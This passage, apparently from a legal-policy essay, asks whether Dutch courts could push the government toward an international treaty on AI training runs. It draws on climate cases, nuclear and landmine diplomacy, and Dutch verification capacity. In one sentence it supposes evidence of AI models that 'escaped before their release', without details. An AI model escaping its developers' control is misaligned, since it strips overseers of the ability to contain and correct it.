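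An order to give reasons seems the most realistic of these orders in the Netherlands. It fits the F-35 case, in which the Supreme Court made the minister reassess a licence but left the result to him. The plaintiff would still have to prove a sufficiently real danger, because a state does not have to give its residents reasons for ignoring every conceivable threat.

The state can also lose a case because its reasons are weak, as it did in Urgenda. If the government said a treaty was unnecessary because the AI Act already protected the public, a plaintiff could respond with evidence about models that had escaped before their release. If it said other countries were unwilling, it would have to show that it had asked them.

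### Can middle powers influence a treaty?

A government could object that all this is pointless because the United States and China will decide. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", Axios reported. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. The Netherlands and Germany are not part of these talks, and the incident channel does not limit which AI systems anyone may train.

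Under the *KlimaSeniorinnen* test, a plaintiff who wants a court to order a government to negotiate must show that a country like the Netherlands has a real prospect of influencing the result.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance, proposed at the United Nations that states should agree not to spread them. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on this in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Ireland kept the idea on the agenda until the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty, but those two states negotiated its central articles.

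Canada, Norway and other countries had more direct success with landmines. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed one in Ottawa 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and several EU countries near Russia have since left. The treaty could still achieve a lot because many of its parties made or used mines. If the United States and China stayed out of a ban on large training runs, it would bind almost none of the companies that carry them out.

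The Netherlands has some experience with AI diplomacy. In February 2023 it hosted the first summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, with South Korea as co-host, and the United States and China both supported the summit's call to action. In 2024 the two host countries introduced a resolution on military AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted. These texts are not binding, and they concern a field that the AI Act leaves to the Member States. But they make it harder for a Dutch government to argue in court that it cannot raise AI risks internationally.

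The Netherlands could also offer in negotiations to help verify a treaty on AI training. Such a treaty would need a way to check who has large numbers of advanced chips, and ASML's records and machines could help with this. The Hague already hosts the organisation that inspects chemical weapons programmes. If the United States and China wanted an agreement but did not trust each other to verify it, they might need a country both could accept, though Dutch export restrictions may have made China less willing to choose the Netherlands.

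All these examples involve governments that wanted to act. A reluctant minister could obey a court by reading out a short statement in Brussels and then doing nothing more, and no judge could prove that a more determined minister would have persuaded the others. A court order would probably achieve the most if the government already supported a treaty in principle but had given it little attention, or if parliament was ready to keep asking about the results.
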